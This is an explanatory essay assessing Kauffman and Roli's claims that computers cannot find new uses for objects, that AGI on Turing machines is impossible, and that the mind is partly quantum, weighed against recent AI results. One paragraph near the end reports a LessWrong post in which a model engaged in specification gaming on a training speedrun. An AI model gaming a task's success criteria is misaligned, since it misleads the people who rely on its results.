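# Stuart Kauffman and Andrea Roli on consciousness, quantum mind and artificial intelligence

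## What Kauffman and Roli claim

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, and Andrea Roli, a computer scientist, argue that living things, unlike computers, can find new uses for the objects around them. They conclude that no program on a conventional computer will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the full range of human cognitive abilities. In *What is consciousness?*, Kauffman and Roli (2023) also propose that the mind is partly quantum and that conscious experience arises when a mind turns a quantum possibility into a fact.

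Kauffman, born in 1939, trained as a physician and became known in the late 1960s for modelling genes as random networks of on-off switches. He has argued ever since that the order in organisms comes from self-organization as well as natural selection. He spent a decade at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. Roli works in the computer science and engineering department of the University of Bologna, on its Cesena campus. His research includes systems poised between order and chaos, which have long interested Kauffman too.

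### The terms

Kauffman and Roli define an affordance as "the possible use, by me, of X to accomplish Y". The word comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who pointed out that a horizontal surface affords a place to sit. A kitchen chair also affords a way to reach a light bulb, if the person is tall enough. The definition also covers evolution, which needs no mind. When a protein that conducts electrons in a cell comes to serve as a strut, the cell lineage is using a new affordance. Jury-rigging is the deliberate use of affordances to solve a problem with whatever objects are at hand, relying on properties they were not made for. Kauffman and Roli's usual example is plugging a leaking ceiling with a cork wrapped in a wax-soaked rag and held in place with duct tape.

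A universal Turing machine is the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, which can run any algorithm supplied as input. A phone comes close, since the same hardware can run a calculator or a chess program. A program's ontology is what it can represent, including objects, their properties and the relations between them. Kauffman and Roli call what lies outside any such list "unprestatable", meaning impossible to list in advance. This is a stronger claim than "hard to predict", because nobody can predict the roll of a die but anyone can list the six possible results. Kauffman and Roli think nobody can list the uses that people will find for a screwdriver over the next thousand years.

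Qualia (singular quale) are the felt qualities of experience. *Is Brain-Mind Quantum?* (2021), which Kauffman wrote with the parapsychologist Dean Radin, gives the example of awareness of a rose's red. A complete account of the nerve signals would still leave that awareness unexplained. The philosopher David Chalmers called this the hard problem of consciousness.

An electron can be in a superposition, a quantum state that combines several possible measurement outcomes, such as spin up and spin down. On Kauffman and Roli's reading, there is then no fact yet about whether the spin is up or down, whereas a coin hidden under a cup is already heads or tails even if the onlooker doesn't know which. Physicists call the change to one definite outcome upon measurement collapse. Kauffman and Roli also call it actualization, because they follow Werner Heisenberg in treating quantum states as real possibilities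 ("potentia") that measurement turns into facts ("actuals").

Kauffman (2014), in *Beyond the Stalemate*, gave an everyday example of how a new fact can change what is possible. Suppose you plan to meet Bill at a shop tomorrow and buy orange juice, and today a sign goes up announcing that the shop has closed. The possibility of tomorrow's meeting vanishes at once, though nothing travelled anywhere to destroy it. The example does not capture what is peculiar to superpositions, whose possibilities, unlike everyday ones, interfere with one another and leave measurable patterns.

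### Two lines of work that met in 2021

Kauffman wrote about a quantum mind well before he wrote about the limits of computers with Roli. In *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009), he suggested that the brain passes back and forth between quantum and classical behaviour, an idea he later developed as the "poised realm". He called the scientific grounds for it "presently weak" and said he had made no progress on qualia.

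By 2014 Kauffman had a proposal about qualia. He worried that if the brain obeys classical physics, its present state determines its next state, just as the positions and speeds of billiard balls determine where they go, and the mind has nothing left to do. Quantum measurement seemed to him a way out. He also noted that people never experience a superposition, only the outcome of a measurement, and suggested that conscious experience accompanies measurement. He considered measurement necessary for experience but not sufficient, since higher brain areas also seemed to matter, and he called much of the essay "highly speculative".

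The other line of work was about evolution. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), Kauffman, Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil argued that no law of the kind found in physics entails the course of evolution. Writing such a law requires first knowing the space of possible states, but evolution keeps adding to that space in ways nobody can specify in advance.

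The two lines came together in *What is consciousness?* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021), a joint paper first released as a preprint. That November, in *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), Kauffman and Roli gave the evolutionary argument a mathematical form, arguing that set theory cannot capture affordances. They discuss minds there mostly as a corollary, that animal behaviour, the brain included, cannot be identical to a disembodied Turing machine. In January 2022, they and Johannes Jaeger of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna applied the argument directly to AGI in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022).

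The consciousness paper appeared in a 2023 issue of the *Biological Journal of the Linnean Society*, in a collection on purpose in living systems. The most recent work in the series is from July 2026. In *Artificial intelligence*, Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026) applied the distinction between the unpredictable and the unprestatable to large language models.

### The chain of claims

The argument of the consciousness paper runs through six claims.

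1. Computers cannot find new affordances. A program deduces consequences from its ontology, and the use of an engine block as a paperweight does not entail its use for cracking coconuts. AGI would have to find such uses, so AGI on a universal Turing machine is impossible.
2. Humans can find them. People "just see" that the corner of the engine block would do for the coconut, and they string several such discoveries together when they jury-rig.
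3. No classical physical system can do it either. An analogue computer works by behaving like the thing it models. But affordances are possibilities, and there is no contradiction in saying that something is possibly so and possibly not so. A classical system is always definitely one or the other, and the authors infer that it cannot mirror affordances.
4. The mind is therefore partly quantum. As further support the authors cite experiments on random number generators, telepathy and precognition, with results up to 7.3 sigma, a measure of distance from chance.
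5. The mind collapses quantum states. The brain becomes entangled with its surroundings, so that the two share one quantum state, and the mind brings that state to a single outcome.
6. We experience the outcome as a quale, and in having the experience we see what we can use things for.

Kauffman and Roli hold the six claims with varying confidence. They write that the claim about classical systems "seems to be new and must survive severe critique". In their conclusion, they call the mind "almost certainly quantum", but describe the idea that it collapses quantum states as a plausible hypothesis. They introduce the link to qualia with the question "Why not?", then offer several considerations in its favour.

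Kauffman and Roli reach "quantum" by elimination, because they consider two kinds of physics and reject the classical one. This is a reasonable way to find a hypothesis to test, but it does not establish that a quantum system would be any better at finding uses for an engine block. Their claims about classical systems and computers also overlap. An ordinary digital computer is a classical system in the relevant sense, so if no classical system can model affordances, no ordinary computer can, whether or not the argument about deduction succeeds. A limit on computers would not imply the same limit on all classical systems, so someone could accept that programs only deduce, reject the argument about classical physics, and still agree with Kauffman and Roli about AGI.

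### AGI without the quantum premise

In their 2022 paper, Roli and colleagues begin with a list of what general intelligence requires, taken from the computer scientist Herbert Roitblat, which includes using common sense, coping with ambiguity and setting one's own goals. They argue that these abilities depend on finding and exploiting affordances, and that affordances exist only for an agent with goals. Goals, in turn, belong to things that maintain themselves. A cell continually rebuilds the parts that make it work, so some things are good for it and others bad. In their view, nothing is good or bad for an algorithm in this way. Its inputs determine its outputs, and its only affordances are those its designers put into its ontology or those it can derive from them.

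That reasoning does not involve superposition, collapse or consciousness. The authors specify that "choice", as they use the word, implies no awareness or mental states, and they ascribe it to bacteria. The 2022 conclusion about AGI would therefore stand even if every experiment on the quantum mind failed. A program that plainly found new affordances would refute that conclusion, but would not resolve the worry about billiard balls that led Kauffman to a quantum mind. In *A third transition in science?*, Kauffman and Roli (2023) give the same order of dependence when they summarize their work. They first rule out general artificial intelligence, and this leads them to consider whether it is plausible that the mind is quantum.

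The separation has a limit, though. Roli and colleagues conclude that "not all organismic behaviors are Turing-computable", a claim about the physical world as well as about software. Anyone who thinks that a computer could in principle simulate everything that happens in a cell will reject it, whether or not it is combined with the quantum mind. Roli and colleagues answer in the 2022 paper by appealing to the way organisms are organized, while Kauffman and Roli appeal to physics in the consciousness paper. A reader may find one of these answers credible and not the other.

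### What machines lack

The inability to find new affordances is the one deficit that appears in all of Kauffman and Roli's joint work on AI. In the 2026 paper, Roli and colleagues express it by saying that the output of current AI systems is to some extent unpredictable but never unprestatable.

Kauffman and Roli argue in both the 2022 paper and the consciousness paper that algorithms cannot have insight. The earlier paper cites Andrew Wiles, who described his route to the proof of Fermat's last theorem as stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, then moving on to the next dark room. Kauffman and Roli maintain that each switch is an insight that no deduction or induction leads to. In the consciousness paper, they give insight a physical basis by likening it to collapse, which is not a deduction either. The likeness is weak evidence for a connection, because a coin toss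 is also not a deduction and nobody considers it an insight.

In the 2022 paper, Roli and colleagues write that "algorithms cannot want anything," since only a self-maintaining organism has goals that matter to it. The consciousness paper mentions goals, and treats agent, goal and affordance as arising together, but its case against computers does not depend on goals.

Qualia and responsible free will belong to the quantum half. Kauffman uses "responsible free will" to mean that a person could have acted differently and that their action was more than an accident. He thinks classical physics rules out the first condition. He argues that quantum randomness allows the first but not the second, because a person isn't responsible for a killing caused by a random event in their brain. Kauffman and Roli suggest that a mind able to influence quantum outcomes by trying would avoid both problems,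 though they say only that responsible free will is then "not ruled out". A digital computer would fail the first condition because its present state determines its next one.

The argument that machines have no qualia is less clear-cut. It works if experience requires a mind that collapses quantum states and computers have no such mind. But in their conclusion, Kauffman and Roli leave open whether every collapse brings some quale with it, which would be a form of panpsychism, the view that experience is everywhere in nature. Kauffman went further in 2014, proposing that electrons are conscious at measurement and have responsible free will. On that view, a computer would contain some experience, because its chips contain many electrons. What it lacked would have to be something else, perhaps the unified experience that Kauffman attributes to entanglement in the brain.

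### From "Strong AI" to AGI on Turing machines

The consciousness paper changed between its first version and its publication. The first version, from 2021, had no passage on robots, and its opening conclusion was "Strong AI is not possible". Philosophers often use "strong AI", after John Searle, for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, while others use it for machines that merely match human abilities. A later revision of the preprint, in which Kauffman and Roli cite work from 2022, has the wording that the journal printed. It specifies both an ability and a class of machine, stating that AGI "based on universal Turing machines" is not possible.

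In the revision, Kauffman and Roli also discuss robots, which they treat as Turing machines with bodies. Their example, a robot that has to discover that an engine block can crack a coconut, had already appeared in their paper with Jaeger. They make a weaker claim about robots than about programs without bodies. They allow that a robot might find a series of new affordances by luck, but only rarely, and over far more time than it has for the task. They still conclude that neither can attain AGI, and in the introduction they still write, without mentioning Turing machines, that AGI "is not possible".

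The longer wording fits the rest of the paper better, because Kauffman and Roli do not think that Turing machines are the only devices people could build. They describe "trans-Turing systems", proposed physical devices that would work partly by quantum means and would not be limited to algorithms. They suggest that living cells may already be such systems and that engineers may be close to making some out of soft matter. The 2022 paper leaves open a similar possibility for robots built from living cells, without relying on quantum physics.

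## The argument from logic that computers cannot find new uses

Kauffman and Roli base their case against computers on the example of an engine block, which can hold down papers and crack coconuts on its corners. In *The World Is Not a Theorem* they add that it can form the chassis of a tractor and hold bottles of wine in its cylinder bores.

Kauffman and Roli make three observations about the uses of an object. First, the number of uses is indefinite. It isn't 17 or 213, and nobody knows how to show that it is infinite. It also changes over time, since nobody in 1265 could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection. Second, the uses have no order. Holding down paper comes neither before nor after cracking coconuts. Third, nobody can deduce one use from another. A block that works as a paperweight must be heavy, but its corners might be too soft and round to crack coconuts.

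All three seem right, although "indefinite" could mean several things. The number of uses may exist but be unknown, there may be no number until someone decides whether cracking a walnut is a different use from cracking a coconut, or there may be no number because the future is open. Kauffman and Roli mostly mean the last of these, and their argument has problems when they express it as a failure of set theory.

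### From uses to "no set theory"

Set theory is the usual foundation of modern mathematics. Kauffman and Roli go through some of its principles and find that each fails for uses that emerge over time.

Kauffman and Roli start with the axiom of extensionality, which makes two sets identical if they have the same members. They write that the axiom fails because nobody can prove that the uses of a screwdriver are the same as the uses of an engine block. But under the axiom, sets with the same members are identical whether or not anyone can prove it. For example, the set of whole numbers n above 2 for which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers is the empty set. The two sets were identical even before Andrew Wiles showed this in the 1990s by proving Fermat's last theorem.

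Kauffman and Roli next turn to numbers. One definition of zero uses the set of all sets that have no members. They translate this as "the set of all objects that have exactly 0 uses", deny that there are any such objects, and conclude that there is no zero. But if every object has some use, then the set of useless objects has no members, which is what the definition requires. The other standard way to define numbers, Peano's axioms, needs a successor relation that leads from each number to the next. Kauffman and Roli object that uses have no successors. But the relation holds between numbers, not between the things people count, so five apples in a bowl can be counted without being in any order.

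The axiom of choice is equivalent to the statement that every set can be well-ordered, meaning arranged so that every non-empty part of it has a first element. Kauffman and Roli say that the uses of an object have no order. But the axiom requires only that some such order exists, however arbitrary. Three uses, for example, can be listed in six orders, and any of them will do. They also say that mathematicians could not take limits without the axiom, but the textbook definition of a limit does not use it.

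A similar but better argument is that a set has definite members, so if there is not yet any fact about how people will use screwdrivers in 3021, there is no definite set of those uses today. This argument does not undermine arithmetic. One can still speak of the set of uses known by a given date, and let that set grow. Kauffman and Roli compare uses to the real numbers of intuitionistic mathematics, in which a number can be a process that unfolds in time, but intuitionists still have numbers and equations.

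Kauffman and Roli's claim was broader in their January 2021 preprint, where they held that affordances "elude a formalization in mathematical terms". The published paper restricts the claim to mathematics based on sets and allows that someone may invent another kind.

Logicians have described affordances with ordinary sets. In *Towards a logic of affordances*, Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues (2025) treat an affordance as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment, each with its properties. For example, dunking a ball takes a tall and agile player, a ball of suitable size and a court with a hoop. Kauffman and Roli could fairly reply that someone had to choose the action and the relevant properties beforehand. So the formalism shows that sets can represent affordances, but not that anyone can list future ones.

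### What the reviewers asked

The journal *Entropy* published the reviews along with the paper. Both reviewers recommended publication. Neither disputed the reading of the axioms, and one restated it with approval. Their questions were about what kind of limit the authors had found.

The first reviewer thought that Kauffman and Roli should have blamed syntax, the handling of symbols by their form alone, rather than deduction as such. The reviewer added that other mathematics, such as category theory, might cope with systems that refer to themselves, as organisms do. Kauffman and Roli added the word "syntactic" and some references, but declined to rename the paper "The world is not a syntactic theorem". Rosinger (2009) had made a similar objection to an earlier paper in which Kauffman appealed to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and had proposed mathematical theories to which the theorem does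 not apply.

The second reviewer asked whether the limit was one of knowledge or of reality, since the positions of all the molecules in an organism might specify a valid space of states that is just too unwieldy to use. Kauffman and Roli answered, "We think the answer is ontological, because possibilities are ontological." In the paper itself, when they discuss Laplace's imagined intellect, which foresees everything because it knows every force and position, they write that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility" and add that people cannot even know which functions will matter.

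If the limit is human, it implies little about what a machine could find. If the limit belongs to reality, the authors need a reason to think that reality is unsettled, and their discussion of axioms doesn't give one.

Kauffman and Roli also respond to the suggestion that evolution follows a path through a vast space of physical states. They argue that biology explains parts by their role in the whole. Hearts exist because they pump blood and so keep animals alive, and no one could have predicted them from a lower-level description. This may be a good explanation of why hearts exist, but the atoms of a heart still have positions and still follow a path through that space.

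Some of the paper's numbers concern a different limit, the time available. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long, far more than the universe has had time to make. But a short rule generates the complete list, so the possible proteins can still be specified in advance.

### A precise version of "unprestatable"

In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, Palessandro (2026) expresses the idea in ordinary set theory, starting from a fixed space of microscopic states. Every large-scale description sorts these states into groups, as "hot" and "cold" sort the possible arrangements of molecules in a cup of tea. Four states can be grouped in only 15 ways, and any finite number of states can be grouped in a finite number of ways. Given enough time, someone could therefore list every possible description of a finite system in advance.

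With infinitely many states, there are more sortings than any rule could list. Palessandro points out that most of them have no physical meaning, so this alone proves little about the descriptions scientists need. A second model therefore starts with a complete list of the variables that could ever matter. Its state is an endless row of binary digits, and the task is to predict the first one. A process runs every computer program in turn, one step at a time, giving program n the number n as input. When program n halts, the process copies digit n into first place. Predicting the first digit then requires knowing digit n, so digit n matters at some point exactly when program n halts. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

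Kauffman and Roli could have accepted the vast space of physical states and kept much of their argument. Even if that space is complete, perhaps nobody can say in advance which variables will matter.

However, the result does not support the distinction Roli and colleagues drew in 2026 between organisms and AI systems, because the background process is itself a computation. On Palessandro's definitions, a computation with unlimited memory can be unprestatable, but a finite deterministic system cannot, whether it is a laptop or a cell. Kauffman and Roli may mean something stronger, that some uses appear on no list at all. Palessandro obtains this stronger result only for infinite systems, living or not.

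### From sets to programs

The argument about programs does not depend on the one about axioms. Roli and colleagues, following the logician Saul Kripke, hold that all algorithms work deductively. A planning program, for example, receives a starting state, a goal and a set of actions with their effects. It can discover that an engine block cracks coconuts if its premises state that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against them breaks those things, and that coconuts are breakable. Without such premises, it cannot infer from the block's use as a paperweight that it can also crack coconuts.

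Kauffman and Roli compare the world of a program to LEGO. The bricks fit together in fixed ways, and the number of possible constructions is enormous, or unlimited if the supply of bricks is unlimited. With sticky tape and a cutter, a builder can join bricks at any angle and cut them into any shape, so the original rules no longer cover everything that can happen.

Kauffman and Roli argue that other forms of reasoning cannot find new uses either. Induction goes from many black ravens to "all ravens are black", but the reasoner already has the categories "raven" and "black". Abduction looks for a likely explanation, such as a dead battery when a car won't start, but the reasoner chooses among causes it already recognizes. Bayesian updating, which adjusts probabilities as evidence comes in, could improve the use of an engine block as a paperweight but would not discover that the block can also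 crack open coconuts.

"Deductive" can describe either how a program runs or how its conclusions about the world relate to its data. Each step of a program follows from its instructions and input, but its conclusions about the world need not follow from its data. For example, a program that has recorded a thousand black ravens may print "the next raven will be black". The code and data determine that output, but the next raven may be white. In the same way, a program can propose a use that its premises do not guarantee and then test whether it works.

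A program does not need a premise about coconuts and corners either. If it represents the block and the coconut as solid bodies with shape, mass and hardness, and simulates their collisions, it can try thousands of movements and find one that splits the shell. It can do this without being given a list of uses or a rule about breakable things. A program that represents whole bricks cannot handle the tape and the cutter, but one that represents pieces of plastic can model a cut.

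Roli and colleagues would say that such a program has only worked out what was implicit in its ontology. That is true, and for some uses it is a limitation. A program that simulates objects without heat cannot find that a hot engine block can fry eggs. But if "new" means "not derivable from anything the program represents", then by definition no program can derive a new use, and this tells us nothing about how many uses a program with a rich physical model could find. Cracking a coconut with an engine block would also no longer count as new for a program that represents shape and hardness, since it could derive that use from those properties alone.

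Kauffman and Roli cite a result, which they share with the economists Abigail Devereaux and Roger Koppl, that no modeller inside the universe can have a complete model of it. That limit applies to people as well as computers, so if an incomplete model prevented computers from finding new uses, people couldn't find them either.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a related objection to another argument that AGI is impossible, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. They hold that AGI would require a mathematical emulation of the human brain, which is too complex for any such model. Rapaport answers that they have ruled out only the kinds of model now known, and that AGI would not need a perfect one anyway, because human intelligence is far from perfect. The first answer is weaker against Kauffman and Roli, whose claim covers every possible program, but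 the second applies to them directly. A machine would not have to list all the uses of a screwdriver to match people at improvising, since no person can do that.

### Meaning and symbols

Kauffman and Roli also argue that Turing machines are "purely syntactic", whereas what organisms do has meaning because it helps them stay alive. A crow uses a stick before anyone has a name or symbol for that use.

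Jaeger, a co-author of the 2022 paper, develops this thought in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). In Jaeger's account, organisms live in a large world, where most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms live in a small world, where every problem is well-defined. Jaeger calls true AGI in the present algorithmic framework "extremely unlikely", a more cautious claim than the 2022 paper's "impossible".

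This may be right about meaning. A program that proposes the engine block may not understand coconuts or care whether anyone eats, but it has still proposed it. The original claim was that computers cannot find new uses, and an observer can check that by looking at what they propose, whether or not the proposals mean anything to the machine.

### The robot and the coconut

A robot can at least bump into things that its program does not describe. Kauffman and Roli imagine one that has been using an engine block as a paperweight and now has to open a coconut. It could succeed by turning the block 40 degrees anticlockwise, tipping it to 24 degrees from the floor, picking up the coconut, and driving it against a corner, stopping before the coconut is ruined. The robot cannot tell from the first turn that it is on the right track. It learns that it has succeeded only when the shell cracks, and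 every attempt takes time because it has to move physical objects.

The difficulty is real. Suppose a task takes five steps, with a hundred options at each. A robot that can tell after every step whether it chose well needs about 500 tries. If it can learn only from the final result, it needs about ten billion tries, which would take 19,000 years at one a minute.

The argument depends heavily on whether the robot has to search without guidance. It can use a dent in the shell as a sign of progress. A robot with a physical model can make most of its attempts in simulation, and one that has broken other things on hard edges will try hard edges early. An adult who "just sees" the use of the corner also draws on experience, having knocked things against other things since infancy.

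Kauffman and Roli give two further reasons to doubt that a robot could find new uses. The robot would have to attach new symbols to new patterns of sensation and movement, and it would have to know which features of the situation are relevant. On symbols, they quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who says that turning sensation into action "is not computation: it is physical dynamics", and they infer that no algorithm can solve the symbol problem. But a robot has cameras and motors, so it has physical dynamics as well as an algorithm. The argument about relevance is harder to answer. Roli and colleagues ask how the robot could know that "hard and sharp" will prove useful while "move to the left" will not. A model of how things break would help it judge this, though perhaps not for every task.

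In 2022, Roli and colleagues wrote that the robot "cannot" connect the steps. In the later paper on consciousness, Kauffman and Roli wrote that it can do so "rarely", but too slowly for the task. They also concede that evolution would find new uses in a world of philosophical zombies, creatures that behave like living things but experience nothing. These creatures would find a use by chance and natural selection would preserve it. Kauffman and Roli write that this process "works but it is slow."

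If unconscious organisms can come upon new uses by accident and keep the ones that work, then finding new uses requires neither insight nor conscious experience. A robot that varies its movements and remembers what succeeded follows the same procedure. Kauffman and Roli could still be right that this would take too long, and a robot that took a million years to find a new use would hardly have general intelligence. But the time needed depends on the number of robots, the quality of their guesses and the speed of their simulations. They don't estimate any of these, and their argument about sets and deduction doesn't limit them.

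### Can a classical system model a possibility?

Kauffman and Roli argue that no classical system, including an analogue computer, can share the structure of possibilities. A classical system cannot both have a property and lack it, whereas "possibly X" and "possibly not X" can both be true. They therefore look to quantum physics instead.

Kauffman and Roli said this claim must survive severe critique, but ordinary modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, creates a difficulty for it. The contradictory of "possibly X" is "not possibly X". "Possibly not X" can be true alongside "possibly X" without breaking the law of non-contradiction. In the standard treatment, "possibly X" is true if X holds in at least one of the situations under consideration. If X holds in one situation and not in another, then "possibly X" and "possibly not X" are both true, even though it is definite in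 each situation whether X holds.

A chess program routinely stores one branch in which White takes the queen and another in which White doesn't, and compares them before choosing a move. Both moves are possible, and the computer's memory is in a single classical state throughout. Gruszczyński and colleagues give a simpler example, a table of six television sets. Sets 4 and 5 have identical entries, so if a collection contains set 4 and not set 5, whether either belongs cannot be determined from the table alone. Each is "possibly" in the collection, in a sense that can be defined in a few lines of set theory.

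Analogue machines don't need to share every feature of what they model. The tide-predicting machines of the nineteenth century reproduced the pattern of the tides with wheels and pulleys, without any water. By the same reasoning, a model of possibilities has to reproduce how they are related, including which exclude each other and which open up others, but it does not have to be indeterminate itself.

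Kauffman and Roli would object that a chess tree and a table represent possibilities, while they mean possibilities that are part of reality. They write that half a million years before the swim bladder evolved from the lungs of fish, there was "no fact of the matter" about whether it would, partly because mutations are often quantum events. Some philosophers think real alternatives do not require indeterminism at the quantum level. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), a system has alternative possibilities if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent choosing between them, even if its underlying processes are deterministic.

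Even if the future of the swim bladder was open, the engine block is different. Perhaps nobody knows whether anyone will ever crack a coconut on it, but whether its corner could crack one depends on the hardness of the metal and the strength of the shell. Both have definite values today that a classical system can represent.

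## How the claim compares with what AI systems do

Roli and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper that "algorithms cannot jury-rig." If they are right, no program will improvise with objects in ways that its premises do not already cover, or have the insights that, on their account, lead mathematicians to new results. They published the paper ten months before ChatGPT's release, when the newest language model they had to consider was GPT-3.

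### New uses for ordinary objects

Psychologists measure a related ability with the Alternate Uses Task, in which people think of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) compares ChatGPT-4o with human participants on this task. The model's ideas were more original than those of less creative participants but less original than those of highly creative ones.

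This is weak evidence against the claim that programs cannot propose new uses. Lists of uses for bricks are common online, so the model may have been recalling other people's ideas. Nobody had to carry out the ideas, and a use that sounds original may not work. The human participants could also draw on uses they had seen or read about, so it is hard to say how many of anyone's answers were new.

Two projects from 2023 came closer to jury-rigging. Yufei Tian and colleagues assembled MacGyver, a benchmark of more than 1,600 problems that require using objects in unusual ways. People did well on familiar kinds of problem and worse where they lacked specialized knowledge. GPT-4 attempted a wider range but often proposed physically impossible steps. In RoboTool, Mengdi Xu and colleagues used a language model to plan robots' actions. One four-legged robot pushed a surfboard into the gap between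 two sofas and walked across.

The RoboTool program received a description of the objects and a set of basic movements, but its input did not state that a surfboard could serve as a bridge. The bridge was implicit in the description, as Roli and colleagues could point out, but a person looking at the sofas and the board gets much the same information by eye. Roli and colleagues would have a stronger objection about relevance, since the experimenters had already decided which objects and properties to describe.

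### A proof and a training record

Roli and colleagues chose mathematics as an example because it is among the most rule-based things people do, and they think that even there discovery is not algorithmic. They describe a riddle in which each row of digits has a value, but algebra yields no simple rule connecting the digits to the values. The solution is to count the closed loops in the digits' shapes, so that an 8 contributes two and a 6 contributes one. They regard this change of perspective as an act of insight, and compare it to Andrew Wiles's image of finding the light switch in a dark room.

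In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as one of 372 mathematical results published together. The computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed the conjecture in 2002. It has a consequence for the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A known method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number of links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is also NP-hard.

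The proof comes with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She complained that the text read like the work of someone on psychedelics and that it cited earlier results by name without explaining them. But she also found "a completely new bizarre code" in it. Proofs in this area usually encode a possible solution redundantly, so that a few spot checks reveal errors, and the choice of code can be a large part of the invention.

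The model could build on earlier human work, as mathematicians do, and people were still making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own amid rumours of the AI proof.

Every proof follows from axioms, so a program that listed all possible proofs would eventually reach this one. That would take far too long, which is why mathematicians have to find ideas worth trying. Either finding the new code required insight, and a program had it, or difficult new mathematics does not always require insight, and a machine without any can produce it. In both cases, mathematics is no longer a good example of something only organisms can do. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also implicit in the axioms, so being implicit in them does not make the program's proof different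 from a human one.

AI systems have also attempted machine learning research. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which three models tried to shorten the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one graphics processor. According to the post, Claude Fable 5 reached the state of the art but also stood out for specification gaming, or meeting the literal requirements of a task while missing its purpose. A model that does this is using the rules for success in a way nobody intended.

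This task is more demanding than the Alternate Uses Task, because a change to the training has to save time as well as sound original. But a faster time may come from adjusting known techniques, so the record does not show that a program invented anything. A stricter test would require a model to match a recent human method that it had never seen.

### The authors' replies

In 2022, Roli and colleagues anticipated some of these objections, including that a deep-learning system finds correlations nobody specified in advance, and so seems to extend its own ontology. They replied that the ontology is implicit in the algorithm's design and training. The system can relate only the variables in its data, and it improves only according to a score its designers chose. Without such guidance, they add, every accidental regularity would look equally meaningful. Jaeger similarly argues that the correlations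 are already in the data, even when people can't easily see them.

A language model's variables, however, are words and pieces of words. People can describe almost any object or use in words, so an ontology built from them excludes very little. Jaeger's point also applies to human discoveries. Johannes Kepler made a discovery when he found that Mars has an elliptical orbit, even though the orbit was already implicit in Tycho Brahe's observations.

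Choosing a score also differs from choosing what a system will produce. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) argues that programmers usually do not know what creative products their algorithms and training data will generate, so the creativity does not come from the designers' intentions. It compares generative AI with evolution, which also overcomes obstacles without intending to. The comparison is awkward for Kauffman, who regards evolution as a prime example of real novelty.

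Another objection was that programs often surprise people. Roli and colleagues replied that surprise shows only the limits of the observer. A chess program may find a move its opponent would never have considered, but the move still follows from the program's code and the position on the board. A program is still an algorithm even when its behaviour is so complicated that the only way to learn its output is to run it.

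*Indeterminism in Large Language Models* analyses indeterminism in the behaviour of leading language models and compares it with physical systems in which chaos amplifies small amounts of noise. This complicates the reply a little but does not help the critics much, because noise can change which answer a model gives without making any new answer possible, and the 2022 paper already allowed for programs that involve chance.

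Kauffman and Roli describe as "quite serious" one last objection, that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated imitation of an agent from a real one by observation. They concede that their argument "may be of no practical importance" in that case. They recall a spot of red light in a San Francisco museum that seems to dodge visitors' hands. Simple feedback moves the light, but people readily see an intention in it. They argue that organisms are different because treating them as agents also helps to explain how they maintain and repair themselves.

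That is a good reason to think that a bacterium is more than a spot of light, but it gives no reason to expect an imitation to fail at a particular task. If a machine perfectly imitated someone improvising with an engine block to open a coconut, it would open the coconut too.

### Unpredictable but not unprestatable

In July 2026, Roli and colleagues applied their distinction between the unpredictable and the unprestatable to large language models. They grant that people sometimes find the models' output surprising, novel and creative, and that there are theoretical and practical limits to predicting it. But they think creativity can also change the space of possibilities itself in ways nobody can foresee, as in the evolution of the biosphere and works of human art. They think current AI does not do this, and they want to use the distinction to identify the tasks AI is best suited for.

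A model's output could be prestatable in the sense that every possible output can be listed in advance. Suppose a model writes 1,000 pieces of text and chooses each from a vocabulary of 100,000. It then has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs, and a short rule generates the complete list. The list includes whatever the model will write, even if nobody can predict which output that will be.

But the same list also contains every human text of that length, including the first description of any future use for a screwdriver. If being on the list makes a text prestatable, human writing is prestatable too. Roli and colleagues could answer that the novelty lies in what the words mean and what people do with them. That is reasonable, but then being on the list doesn't rule out novelty in a language model's text either, because that text may also describe a use that nobody has thought of.

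*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion to theirs for different reasons. It accepts that AI agents can produce valuable, novel and surprising results by combining ideas or exploring an existing field. It denies that they come close to transformational creativity, which changes the concepts of the field, partly because they work with tools that people designed around existing ideas. This reason is weak, since Galileo helped overturn the astronomy of his day with a telescope, an instrument first used for looking at distant things on Earth. The paper also notes that original outputs tend to follow original prompts. This is a better reason for caution, because some of the credit may belong to the person who wrote the prompt.

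### What could count against the claim

If we accept all of Roli and colleagues' replies, it is hard to describe an output that would refute their claim. Whatever use a program finds, they can say that it was implicit in the data or that the program only imitated discovery. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss each new achievement of AI and name another that would change their minds. This does not quite describe Roli and colleagues, who gave their main replies before most of the achievements. But replies that fit every possible result still protect a claim from evidence.

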